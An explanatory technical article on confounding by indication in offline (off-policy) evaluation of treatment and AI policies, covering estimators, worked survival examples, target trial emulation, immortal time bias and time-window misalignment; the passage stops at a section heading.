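# Confounding by indication in the offline evaluation of AI policies: how it distorts estimates and how to audit for it

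## Why records of needed treatment mislead offline evaluation

Confounding by indication is a bias that arises when the reason for choosing an action also affects the outcome. Doctors treat sicker patients more, and sicker patients die more often, so simply comparing treated with untreated patients can make a useful treatment look harmful. The term comes from epidemiology, where an indication is the medical reason for giving a treatment. Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies*, illustrate it with calcium channel blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and for angina, chest pain caused by heart disease. A study had linked the drugs to heart attacks. Critics replied that the link arose because the drugs were prescribed to patients with angina, which itself raises the risk of a heart attack.

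The same bias affects attempts to predict from records of past decisions how a new decision policy would perform. A hospital might want to know, before any patient depends on it, whether software that recommends treatments would save more lives than its clinicians do. A company might want to compare two AI systems using records in which staff brought in, overruled or switched systems more often on harder tasks. In both cases, people chose the recorded actions for reasons that are often related to the outcomes.

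### Policies, logs and policy values

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. A log is a record of past situations, the actions taken in them and the outcomes. The behaviour policy is the rule or habit that produced the actions in the log, and it is usually human and unwritten. The evaluation policy is the new policy whose performance we want to estimate. Its policy value is what the average outcome would be if it chose every action.

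The direct way to learn a policy's value is to run the policy on many patients and average the results. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that hospitals often cannot do this and first need an estimate from historical data. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the value of one policy, called the evaluation policy, from a log that a different policy produced.

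### A log of 1,000 patients

Suppose a log covers 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Clinicians treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 0.50 to 0.60 in severe cases and from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild ones.

| Severity | Action | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Treated | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Severe | Untreated | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
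| Mild | Treated | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Mild | Untreated | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

Now suppose the log has no column for severity. An analyst finds 500 treated patients, of whom 335 survived, and 500 untreated patients, of whom 410 survived. "Always treat" appears to have a value of 0.67 and "never treat" a value of 0.82. The log records the results of the clinicians' own policy, so its value needs no estimation. It is 0.745, since 745 of the 1,000 patients survived.

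If everyone received treatment, the survival rate would be 0.60 in one half of the patients and 0.95 in the other, so the true value of treating everyone is an overall survival rate of 0.775. For treating nobody, it is 0.70.

| Policy | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Clinicians' practice | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Always treat | 0.67 | 0.775 |

The estimate reverses the true ranking. "Never treat" appears to be 7.5 percentage points better than current practice but is actually 4.5 points worse, so a hospital that acted on the estimate would have 45 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

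The error arises because 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated. Without treatment, the treated group's survival would have been 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58, compared with 0.82 in the untreated group. Treatment raised the treated group's survival from 0.58 to 0.67, a gain of 9 points, but that group's expected survival was already 24 points lower before treatment. Comparing the two groups directly combines these differences (9 − 24 = −15), so treatment appears to reduce survival by 15 points.

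Learned policies have picked up this pattern from real records. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

### How confounding differs from selection bias and chance

Psaty and colleagues stress that confounding by indication is conceptually the same as other confounding and has the same remedies. It differs in how readily it occurs. They observe that unforeseen side effects are less prone to it than intended effects, because doctors can't consider an unforeseen effect when they prescribe. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is prone to it because the outcome that defines a policy's value is usually the one clinicians were trying to improve.

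Selection bias concerns which cases enter or stay in the log. Suppose a coin toss had decided each patient's treatment, regardless of severity. Survival would be 0.775 with treatment and 0.70 without. If half of the untreated survivors went home and never entered the log, survival among the recorded untreated patients would fall to 0.54, and treatment would appear to improve survival by 24 percentage points instead of 7.5. That log has no confounding, and recording severity would not correct the estimate.

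The literature does not consistently distinguish confounding by indication from selection bias. *COSMOS-E*, a guidance document for reviews of observational studies, reserves "selection bias" for distortions in who or what enters a study or analysis, and says that people often misuse the term for groups that differ in prognosis. The *Cochrane Handbook*, in a passage quoted in *Observational evidence and strength of evidence domains*, counts confounding by indication as a kind of selection bias. The distinction matters in an audit because correcting for confounding requires data on the reasons for action, while correcting for selection bias requires data on the missing cases.

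A trial that assigns treatment by coin toss can by chance put more of the severely ill patients in one group, but the next trial may put more of them in the other. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide to clinical research for kidney transplant specialists, distinguishes this random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from systematic error, which does not depend on sample size.

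### The main estimators

Several OPE methods estimate a policy's value from a log. We write $x$ for the recorded situation, $a$ for the action, $y$ for the outcome and $n$ for the number of records. The propensity $\pi_b(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi_e(a \mid x)$ is the corresponding probability for the evaluation policy.

Direct regression starts from a model $\hat q(x,a)$ of the average outcome after each action in each situation. The estimate is the average of the model's predictions for the actions that the evaluation policy would take:

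$$\hat V_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)$$

With severity in the log, the model for treated patients predicts 0.60 for severe cases and 0.95 for mild ones, and its average over the 1,000 patients is 0.775. This estimate depends entirely on the model. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that if the estimates of $q$ do not converge to the truth, the estimate of the policy value does not either.

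Importance weighting needs no model of outcomes. It takes the outcomes in the log and counts each one more or less heavily, according to how much likelier the action is under the evaluation policy than under the behaviour policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

For "always treat", the numerator of the weight is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Treated severe patients had a propensity of 0.8, so each has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Treated mild patients had a propensity of 0.2, so each has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 240 severe survivors then count as 300 and the 95 mild survivors as 475. The total is 775 out of 1,000, which matches the true value of 0.775. The same calculation for "never treat" gives 50 × 5 + 360 × 1.25 = 700 out of 1,000, or 0.70.

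The two methods agree because weighting by propensities and averaging over the groups are mathematically equivalent when both use the exact frequencies in the data, as Miguel Hernán and James Robins prove in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Their estimates differ in practice because real logs have too many kinds of situation for simple counting, so analysts have to model outcomes for regression and propensities for weighting.

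When a case involves several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios at every step, as Gottesman and colleagues set out:

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

Because the ratios are multiplied, a patient with a ratio of 2 at each of ten decisions gets a weight of 1,024. A few such patients can dominate the estimate.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It starts from the regression estimate and adds a weighted average of the regression's errors on the logged actions:

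$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{reg}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(y_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)$$

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended doubly robust estimation from single decisions to sequences, aiming to combine the low variance of regression with the lack of bias of importance weighting. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is good if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known, according to *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

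For the 1,000 patients, the estimate is correct if either the regression or the propensities are correct. A regression that ignores severity might predict a survival probability of 0.67 for every treated patient. Among the treated severe patients, it predicts 268 survivors and there were 240. With correct propensities, that error of −28 is multiplied by a weight of 1.25 to give −35. Among the treated mild patients, it predicts 67 survivors and there were 95, and that error of +28 is multiplied by a weight of 5 to give +140. The total correction is 105 survivors per 1,000, which raises the estimate from 0.67 to 0.775. If instead the regression is correct and the propensities are wrong, the errors sum to zero in each group, so there is no correction and the estimate is again 0.775.

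Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) is regression for sequences of decisions. It estimates a function $Q(x,a)$, the expected total of future outcomes after taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the evaluation policy from then on. The estimate begins at zero everywhere. For each logged step, with immediate outcome $r$ (the "reward") and next situation $x'$, the analyst computes a target

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid x')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(x',a')$$

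where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes count. A regression of these targets on the situations and actions gives the next version, $\hat Q_k$, and the procedure repeats. The first round covers only the immediate outcome, the second looks one decision further, and so on until the whole course of treatment is in the estimate. Averaging $\hat Q$ over the starting situations, with the evaluation policy's actions, gives the policy value. When there is only one decision nothing remains to repeat. Sontag (2019), in *Causal Inference and Predicting Counterfactuals II*, makes the same point about the closely related method of fitted Q-learning: with a single action it is identical to ordinary adjustment for recorded variables.

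With severity removed from the log again, regression can only predict 0.67 for treated patients. The propensity of treatment is 500 out of 1,000, so each treated patient has a weight of 2. The 335 survivors therefore count as 670, and importance weighting also gives 0.67. Doubly robust estimation gives the same value because the regression's errors sum to zero, and so does FQE because there is only one decision. Agreement among estimators is therefore no evidence against confounding. Double robustness doesn't help here, because it protects against a poor model of the recorded variables, and the problem is a missing variable. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) sorts existing estimators into regression, weighting and combined types, and concludes that none of them can handle unmeasured confounding.

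### The three assumptions

These estimators all need three assumptions for their results to be interpreted as policy values, which *Causal Inference* calls consistency, exchangeability and positivity. If all three hold, an analyst can treat the log as if it came from an experiment that assigned actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded situation.

Consistency means that a patient's logged outcome is the one the same action would have produced under the evaluation policy. It fails when one word covers different actions. If "treated" in the log means a dose within the hour, but the evaluation policy would give the dose the next morning, the logged outcomes are those of a different action.

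The second assumption is that the log records every confounder, meaning every cause of both action and outcome. Formally, $Y^a$, the outcome a patient would have under action $a$, is independent of the actual action among patients with the same recorded $x$. Confounding by indication violates this assumption only when the log omits the reason for the action. For example, treating patients according to severity does not bias an estimate that adjusts for severity.

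*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) formalizes the case where evaluation fails. The situation has a recorded part $x$ and an unrecorded part $u$. The behaviour policy $\pi_b(a \mid x,u)$ depends on both, while the evaluation policy $\pi_e(a \mid x)$ can depend only on $x$. An analyst who lacks $u$ can estimate only the average propensity across its values. In the example, that average is 0.5, but calculating the correct weights requires the separate propensities, 0.8 and 0.2.

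The remaining assumption, overlap, requires the log to contain the actions the evaluation policy would take in every kind of situation, so $\pi_b(a \mid x)$ must be above zero wherever $\pi_e(a \mid x)$ is. If clinicians treated every severe patient, the log would hold no evidence on how severe patients do without treatment, and no method could find the value of "never treat" without guessing. A strong indication can therefore make evaluation harder even when the log records it. If the log omits the indication, an overlap check can easily pass even though overlap fails. With severity missing, the example shows half of the patients treated and half untreated, and it would show the same split if clinicians had treated all of the severe patients and none of the mild.

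An analyst can often check overlap by counting, but nobody can check for unrecorded confounders this way. *Causal Inference* explains that the test would have to compare the outcomes of patients who received an action with the outcomes the other patients would have had under it, which are unknown. For example, a second hospital might decide by coin toss and use a treatment that lowers survival from 0.82 to 0.67. Its log, without severity, would show 335 survivors among 500 treated patients and 410 among 500 untreated, the same counts as in the first hospital's log of 1,000 patients. Because the first hospital's treatment saves lives, an analyst would need to know how the clinicians decided in order to tell the two cases apart.

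Such knowledge often points to reasons that no database holds. According to the RECORD-PE guideline for drug studies, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, treatment follows an expected prognosis, which an individual professional forms about an individual patient. A doctor may act on a patient's colour or breathing without recording either. Gottesman and colleagues warn that even a confounder in the hospital's data may be lost when analysts compress a patient's history into a few features. Yet most methods for learning from logs assume that the data include everything that influenced the logged decisions, according to Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*.

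The assumptions are harder to meet for sequences of decisions, because they must hold at every decision, given the whole history up to that point. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that when hidden factors can affect every decision, even a little confounding at each one can heavily bias the estimate.

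### Which way the bias runs

For a single decision the size and direction of the error follow from a short calculation. Let $p(u)$ be the probability that a patient with unrecorded condition $u$ receives the action, and $m(u)$ the average outcome under that action. The true value of giving everyone the action is the plain average of $m(u)$. The log yields the average among those who received it, in which each condition counts in proportion to $p(u)$. The difference is

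$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(p(u),\,m(u)\bigr)}{\text{average of } p(u)}$$

where the covariance is negative if the action goes mostly to patients with poor prospects and positive if it goes mostly to patients with good ones. For treatment in the example it is −0.0525. Dividing by 0.5 gives −0.105, the gap between 0.67 and 0.775. For withholding treatment the gap is +0.12.

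So the bias makes whatever the healthier patients received look better than it is. If the same clinicians treat 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, perhaps because they think the severe patients are too frail, survival is 0.88 among the treated and 0.58 among the untreated. A treatment that raises survival by 7.5 percentage points then appears to raise it by 30. *Causal Inference* describes a similar case, in which doctors prefer to give heart transplants to non-smokers and the investigators do not know this.

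Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* gives examples from medicine. Children who had taken paracetamol seemed more likely to develop asthma, possibly because asthma was linked to the fevers and infections the drug was given for. In another study, one class of heart drugs seemed to outperform an older class, but many patients on the older drugs may have started them just after a heart attack, when their risk was high, and adjustment for propensity may not have removed the difference. With influenza vaccine, the error can go in either direction, depending on whether chronically ill or healthy people are more likely to get vaccinated.

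An auditor who knows roughly why people acted can often predict whether an estimate is too high or too low. If an action was a last resort and still looks good in the log, confounding by severity is unlikely to be the reason. A favourable estimate for doing less deserves more suspicion if the mild cases were the ones that received less treatment.

### Why more data does not help

Adding patients to the log does not reduce the bias, but it does narrow the confidence interval, the range that analysts report to express uncertainty from chance. A larger log therefore makes the wrong estimate look more certain. When severity is missing, the 95% interval for "never treat" runs from about 0.79 to 0.85 with 1,000 patients and from 0.817 to 0.823 with 100,000. Both intervals exclude the true value, 0.70. A log of only 40 patients would typically give an interval of about 0.65 to 0.99, which contains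 the true value but is too wide to be useful.

Digoxin, an old heart drug, is a real example that has been studied in both observational studies and randomised trials. Doctors learn to give it to sicker patients. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) pooled the studies by type of analysis and compared deaths with and without the drug. A risk ratio above 1 means more deaths with digoxin.

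| Type of analysis | Patients | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Observational, unadjusted | 331,935 | 1.76 (1.57 to 1.97) |
| Observational, adjusted | 245,049 | 1.61 (1.31 to 1.97) |
| Observational, matched on propensity | 414,604 | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| Randomised trials | 8,406 | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |

The matched studies, which compare patients with similar estimated probabilities of treatment, had about fifty times as many patients as the trials. Their interval still excludes the trials' finding of no effect on deaths. Better use of recorded variables moved the estimate most of the way to the trials' result, and Ziff and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to prescription bias that statistical adjustment does not fully remove.

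Part of the gap between the observational and trial results has other causes. All seven trials enrolled people with heart failure, while the observational studies also covered other patients. Among people with heart failure or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the unadjusted ratio was 1.33 instead of 1.76. The matched ratio in those patients was still 1.18, although matched studies that reported hazard ratios, which take the timing of deaths into account, found no difference. The trial result has held up. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac glycosides in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*, pooled six randomised trials of digoxin and the closely related drug digitoxin, with 8,488 patients in total. They found a hazard ratio for death of 0.98 (interval 0.92 to 1.04).

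## Writing the offline claim as a target trial

Researchers could check the digoxin estimates against randomised trials, but most offline claims have no such trial. An analyst can still write down the trial that would test the claim and then emulate each part of it using existing records. Miguel Hernán and James Robins formalised this method, called target trial emulation, in 2016. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) describes observational studies as often beginning with an available database and a broad comparison of exposed and unexposed people. In an emulation, the analyst defines the trial before turning to the data.

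The table shows the protocol filled in for two invented claims. One is that a dosing policy for sepsis would save more patients than clinicians do. The other is that a coding agent (an AI system that edits software on its own) would resolve 60% of a company's tickets (requests for fixes and changes).

| Item | Sepsis dosing policy | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in intensive care who meet the criteria for sepsis, judged from data available at that hour | Every ticket in the chosen repositories this year, judged from its text at opening |
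| Strategies compared | The software's doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs at every review, or usual dosing | One version of the agent with fixed tools and budget and no human help, or usual handling by staff |
| Assignment | Trial: random. Log: clinicians chose, for reasons such as blood pressure, blood tests and earlier doses | Trial: random. Log: staff chose, for reasons such as ticket type, urgency and apparent difficulty |
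| Time zero | The hour in which the patient first meets the criteria | The opening of the ticket |
| Follow-up | 90 days, including time after discharge | 30 days, including time after the agent gives up |
| Outcome | Survival to day 90 | A fix accepted within 7 days, with no reversal or reopening by day 30 |
| Causal contrast | Survival if the policy set every dose, minus survival under usual dosing | Share resolved if the agent received every eligible ticket, and the same share for staff |
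| Analysis | Adjustment for the recorded reasons at every dose, planned before anyone compares outcomes | Adjustment for the recorded reasons at opening, planned before anyone compares outcomes |

### What each item settles

The eligibility criteria determine which tickets count in the denominator. The claim that an agent resolves 60% of all tickets is much stronger than the claim that it resolves 60% of the tickets staff thought suitable for it. The protocol must also describe the strategies exactly enough for someone to carry them out. If the supplier updated the agent halfway through the log, the log contains two strategies, and treating them as one violates the consistency assumption. Noma lists this as a frequent problem, along with lumping together different doses and add-on treatments.

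Under assignment, the claimant lists the reasons people had for acting and marks which ones are in the log. Noma advises choosing adjustment variables because they are needed to make the groups comparable, not merely because they predict the action. The adjustment should exclude variables that the action may already have changed.

The processing that turns raw records into a log must also preserve the recorded reasons. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that, when both policies are known, an analyst can safely merge two kinds of history into one record only if each action has the same importance weight in both. Otherwise the policy value may remain undetermined however large the log grows.

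The log of 1,000 patients shows how uncertain an estimate can become when severe and mild cases are merged. Treated severe patients had a weight of 1.25 and treated mild patients a weight of 5. Suppose an analyst knows that clinicians treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, but can't tell which patients were which. The 335 treated survivors could include none of the 100 treated mild patients or all of them. If none, survival with treatment is 335/400 among severe patients and zero among mild ones, so the value of "always treat" is 0.42. If all, survival is 235/400 among severe patients and 1 among mild ones, so the value is 0.79. The analyst can't narrow that range using the log. If clinicians had tossed a coin for every patient, both weights would be 2 and merging the groups would do no harm.

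The follow-up period and the outcome need equally careful definitions. A ticket may be closed without being resolved, and a patient who leaves hospital alive may die a week later. If reviewers inspect the agent's fixes more closely than their colleagues', the measured outcome depends on who did the work.

For the causal contrast, Noma distinguishes intention-to-treat effects, which compare the strategies people start with regardless of what they do later, from per-protocol effects, which compare full adherence to each strategy. Policy values are per-protocol quantities because they describe what would happen if the policy chose every action. A hospital that shows doctors a recommended dose and lets them decline it will get a different result. Estimating that result from a log that predates the software requires further assumptions, because the log has no record of how doctors respond to the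 software's advice.

### Time zero and immortal time

In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, receives an assignment and enters follow-up at the same moment. An analyst working from logs can place these three events at different times, which can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

Suppose a drug has no effect. Clinicians toss a coin for each of 1,000 patients on admission to decide who will receive it at the end of the first day. During that day 100 patients die, 50 of them assigned to the drug and 50 not. Of the 900 who remain, 450 get the drug and 450 do not, and 90 in each group die later.

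An analyst now compares patients who ever received the drug with patients who never did. Of the 450 recipients, 90 died (20%). Of the 550 non-recipients, who include everyone who died on the first day, 190 died (34.5%). The useless drug appears to cut mortality by 14.5 percentage points. The first day is immortal time for the recipients because they had to survive it to count as recipients. Starting follow-up at the end of that day removes the error, since 90 of 450 patients then die in each group. Adjusting for severity would not remove it, because the coin toss did not depend on severity.

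The same error can occur with tickets. Suppose staff assign 400 tickets to an agent, which submits fixes for 300 of them, and 240 of those fixes hold. If the company labels a ticket as the agent's only once a fix arrives, the success rate is 80%. The rate is 60% if the company counts all 400 assigned tickets. In the first calculation, the company decides which tickets are eligible using information from after time zero, namely whether the agent submitted a fix.

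A related mistake is to compare people who already use a treatment with people who do not. The first group is missing people who were harmed by the treatment early or could not tolerate it. Similarly, the teams that still use a coding agent after six months are probably the ones whose work suits it. The usual remedy in medicine is to compare people starting one drug with people starting another for the same condition.

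These errors are common. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies and depletion of susceptibles, the loss of patients harmed early, in 44%. It also describes a Swedish registry study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation gave mortality hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, consistent with the trial, while traditional analyses with time-related biases reversed the association.

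Sometimes the data do not allow the right time zero. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which emulated 32 drug trials with US insurance claims. In three of the trials, patients began anti-clotting drugs in hospital, where claims do not record medication. The researchers had to start follow-up at the first prescription after discharge, so they missed the early benefit and everyone who died in hospital. In PLATO, one of the three, the trial's hazard ratio was 0.84 and the emulation's was 0.92.

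### Misaligned clocks in records of repeated decisions

When a policy makes many decisions, each one needs its own time zero. The situation given to the policy must contain what was known just before the action and nothing later. Many researchers instead cut each hospital stay into fixed windows and combine everything that happened within each one. Four-hour windows are standard in reinforcement-learning research on sepsis, according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026). Such windows can make an observation recorded after an action appear to come before it, or the reverse.

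The simplest misalignment comes from taking the situation and the action from the same time window. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at one o'clock, a nurse gives fluid ten minutes later, and the pressure is 70 by three. The log pairs the fluid with the window's average pressure of 62.5, although the last reading before the nurse acted was 55. The average also includes part of the fluid's effect, so patients who responded well look as if they had been less ill to begin with. An analyst who adjusts for this average therefore removes some of the benefit that the evaluation should measure.

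The recommended fix is to shift the observations back by one window, so that each action follows the average of the window before it. Frost and colleagues show that this creates a different problem. In 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions, they looked for reactive pairs, in which an abnormal glucose reading preceded a matching change in the insulin rate. When both events fall into one window, the shifted log pairs the insulin with the previous window's glucose, so the reading that prompted the change appears after it, as if it were a result.

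More than 70% of the pairs had this inversion, even with one-hour windows, because the clinicians acted quickly. The median delay between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window.

High glucose is the indication for more insulin. When the inversion places a glucose reading after the dose it prompted, the analyst no longer adjusts for it, and extra insulin seems to be followed by high glucose. Preprocessing has then introduced confounding that the analyst could have adjusted for using the raw database.

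To measure the consequences, Frost and colleagues ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. A trained policy made the clinician's decisions, at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They made several versions of the log: one with the original timing, one that treated every 10-minute step as a new decision, and others with two-hour or four-hour windows. They trained three learning algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and ran the learned policies in the simulator.

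Policies trained on the four-hour logs all performed worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original log. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) did not reveal this. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original log, but for the logs with two-hour and four-hour windows it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. An evaluation that uses the same distorted records as training is distorted too, so a good score is not evidence that the policy is safe.

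The simulator is simpler than a hospital, and its decision times were unrelated to the patients' condition. Real clinicians return sooner to patients who are deteriorating, so the timing of their decisions carries information about severity that fixed windows discard. Fixed windows are widespread. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data and 45 relied only on retrospective evaluation. Shorter windows seem to help. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun, 2026) compared several window lengths and found the best overall performance and stability with one- and two-hour windows and a fixed behaviour policy.

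Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural times of decisions. FQE needs only a small change for this. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ collects the discounted rewards in between, the regression target becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t} \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid x')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(x',a')$$

so a decision that stood for two hours and one that stood for ten minutes no longer count as equal steps.

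### Cloning, censoring and weighting

In the example of the useless drug, moving time zero to the end of the first day removed the immortal time. It also meant that the analysis no longer addressed what to do on admission, which a hospital may want to know. If the strategies are "give the drug by the end of day 1" and "give no drug on day 1", every patient's record is compatible with both on admission, so the analyst can't yet put anyone in a single group.

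The solution has three steps. The analyst first clones the 1,000 patients, placing one copy of each in both groups. The analyst then censors the copies, ending a copy's follow-up when the patient's treatment departs from that copy's strategy. At the end of day 1, the first group loses the copies of the 450 living patients who did not get the drug, and the second loses the copies of the 450 who did. The 100 early deaths stay in both groups because those patients had not departed from either strategy.

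The last step is weighting. Half of the living copies in each group have left, so each remaining copy gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, counting for itself and for one that left. The 90 later deaths therefore count as 180, and adding the 100 early deaths gives 280 out of 1,000 in each group. Both strategies have a mortality of 28%, as they should when the drug does nothing.

That weight of 2 is an importance weight. A fixed strategy gives probability 1 to the action it prescribes and 0 to every other action, so the product of ratios from off-policy evaluation (OPE) becomes

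$$\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x_t)} = \prod_{t}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t \text{ follows the strategy}\}}{\pi_b(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

A departure from a strategy makes one factor zero and therefore the whole weight zero, which has the same effect as censoring. Both strategies leave the choice to the clinicians until the end of day 1, so $\pi_e$ equals $\pi_b$ and the ratio is 1 until then. The patients who died early therefore keep a weight of 1.

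*From Cumulative Weights to Marginal Density Ratios* (Ke, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the weights used in emulations. It multiplies the treatment weights by the inverse probabilities of staying under observation at each visit. OPE needs the same extra factor when cases drop out of the log. Many emulations also use stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in each numerator with a probability based on fewer variables and so usually stay closer to 1.

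Long sequences of decisions cause the same problem in target trial emulation as in OPE, because few patients remain compatible with the policy and those who do get large weights. If clinicians' decisions each match the policy with probability 0.8, about 11% of patients are still compatible with it after ten decisions and 1.2% after twenty, when each uncensored patient has a weight of 87. Ke and colleagues use a method from OPE that compares how often each patient state occurs under the target strategy and in the log, instead of multiplying probabilities along each history. Their simulations favoured this method, but it works only if the current state retains everything in the history that matters for the outcome.

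The weights also correct only for recorded reasons for abandoning a strategy. If doctors abandon it when a patient looks worse, and nobody records how the patient looked, the patients who remain are healthier in a way the weights can't correct for.

### Cases that are eligible more than once

A patient with sepsis may be a candidate for a new drug on Monday and again on Tuesday, and an unclaimed ticket is available every morning. Analysts can treat each occasion as a new trial with its own time zero. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trials that start on calendar dates, such as one each month, from trials that start a set time after an event such as admission. In the second kind, the group shrinks and changes from one trial to the next as patients leave it.

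This uses more of the data, but it changes which population the claim's average describes. If every open ticket counts once a day, a ticket that stays open for ten days counts ten times, and long-open tickets are probably the hard ones. In data from an intensive care unit, Gervasoni and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.68 at the first visit and 5.7 at the second. The pooled figure of 2.53 described neither group of patients. They propose choosing the weights openly, whether equal for every trial, proportional to the number of eligible patients, or adjusted to match the patients present at the start.

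In *Comparing causal estimands from sequential nested versus single point target trials*, Wiener, Latour and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this can make by simulating a liver disease that could only get worse. The drug halved the risk of a bad outcome in low-severity patients but cut it by only 10% in high-severity ones. In a trial that enrolled each person once, 25% had high severity. With repeated entry, the share reached 70% among treated entries in some scenarios. Even after full adjustment for confounding, the estimated risk ratio for treated entries was about 15 to 19% higher than the single trial's. Reweighting to the severity at first entry removed the gap. There was also no gap when the drug's relative effect was the same for everyone.

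The same choice arises when an analyst averages predicted values for a sequential policy. Averaging over patients at admission weights each patient equally, while averaging over every logged hour gives more weight to patients with long stays.

### How well emulations match real trials

RCT-DUPLICATE tested the method under favourable conditions. The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders seemed measurable in insurance claims, and registered every protocol before the analysis. They matched patients on estimated propensity to balance more than 100 characteristics. Across all trials, the correlation between the emulated and randomised effects was 0.82, and 66% of the emulated estimates fell inside the trial's 95% interval.

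The team then split the trials by how closely they had been able to copy each design with the claims data. The correlation was 0.93 in the 16 closer emulations and 0.53 in the other 16. Wang and Schneeweiss made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Slides from Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (May 2026) give slightly different correlations of 0.80 overall and 0.94 for the closer emulations.

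Individual emulations can have large errors even when the overall correlation is high. The average difference between emulation and trial was close to zero, but the 95% range for a single pair ran from roughly a third below the trial's hazard ratio to almost half above it. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, while the emulation gave 1.13 and would have led to the opposite conclusion. Patients entering that trial had to stop their existing medication, which can itself cause flare-ups. Ordinary practice has no equivalent, so the emulation may have estimated a different effect.

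The later and broader review by Wang, Tang and colleagues covers 106 pairs of estimates from 49 studies. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs with more closely matched designs. These figures include a July 2026 correction, which lowered the overall correlation from 0.59. In 83% of pairs, the ratio between the two estimates was between 0.70 and 1.43.

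Researchers usually knew the trial's result before they began emulating it, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so selective publication may make emulations look more accurate than they are. The RCT-DUPLICATE team, however, finished two emulations before the trial results were reported. Both agreed with the trials on all three of the project's measures, although one trial had a very wide interval. Drugs were the intervention in 99 of the 106 pairs, and many of these comparisons concern the choice of one drug at one moment, so they offer limited support for a claim about a policy that sets doses every few hours.

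Readers can judge an emulation only if its authors publish the protocol. Of 200 emulation studies that Hansford (2023) reviewed, 113 did not describe the target trial's protocol and how they had emulated it. The TARGET Statement (Cashin et al., 2025) is a 21-item checklist for specifying each part of the target trial and explaining how the study reproduced it with the data. Noma recommends it for any observational study that explicitly emulates a target trial.

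### Confounding that a good protocol leaves in place

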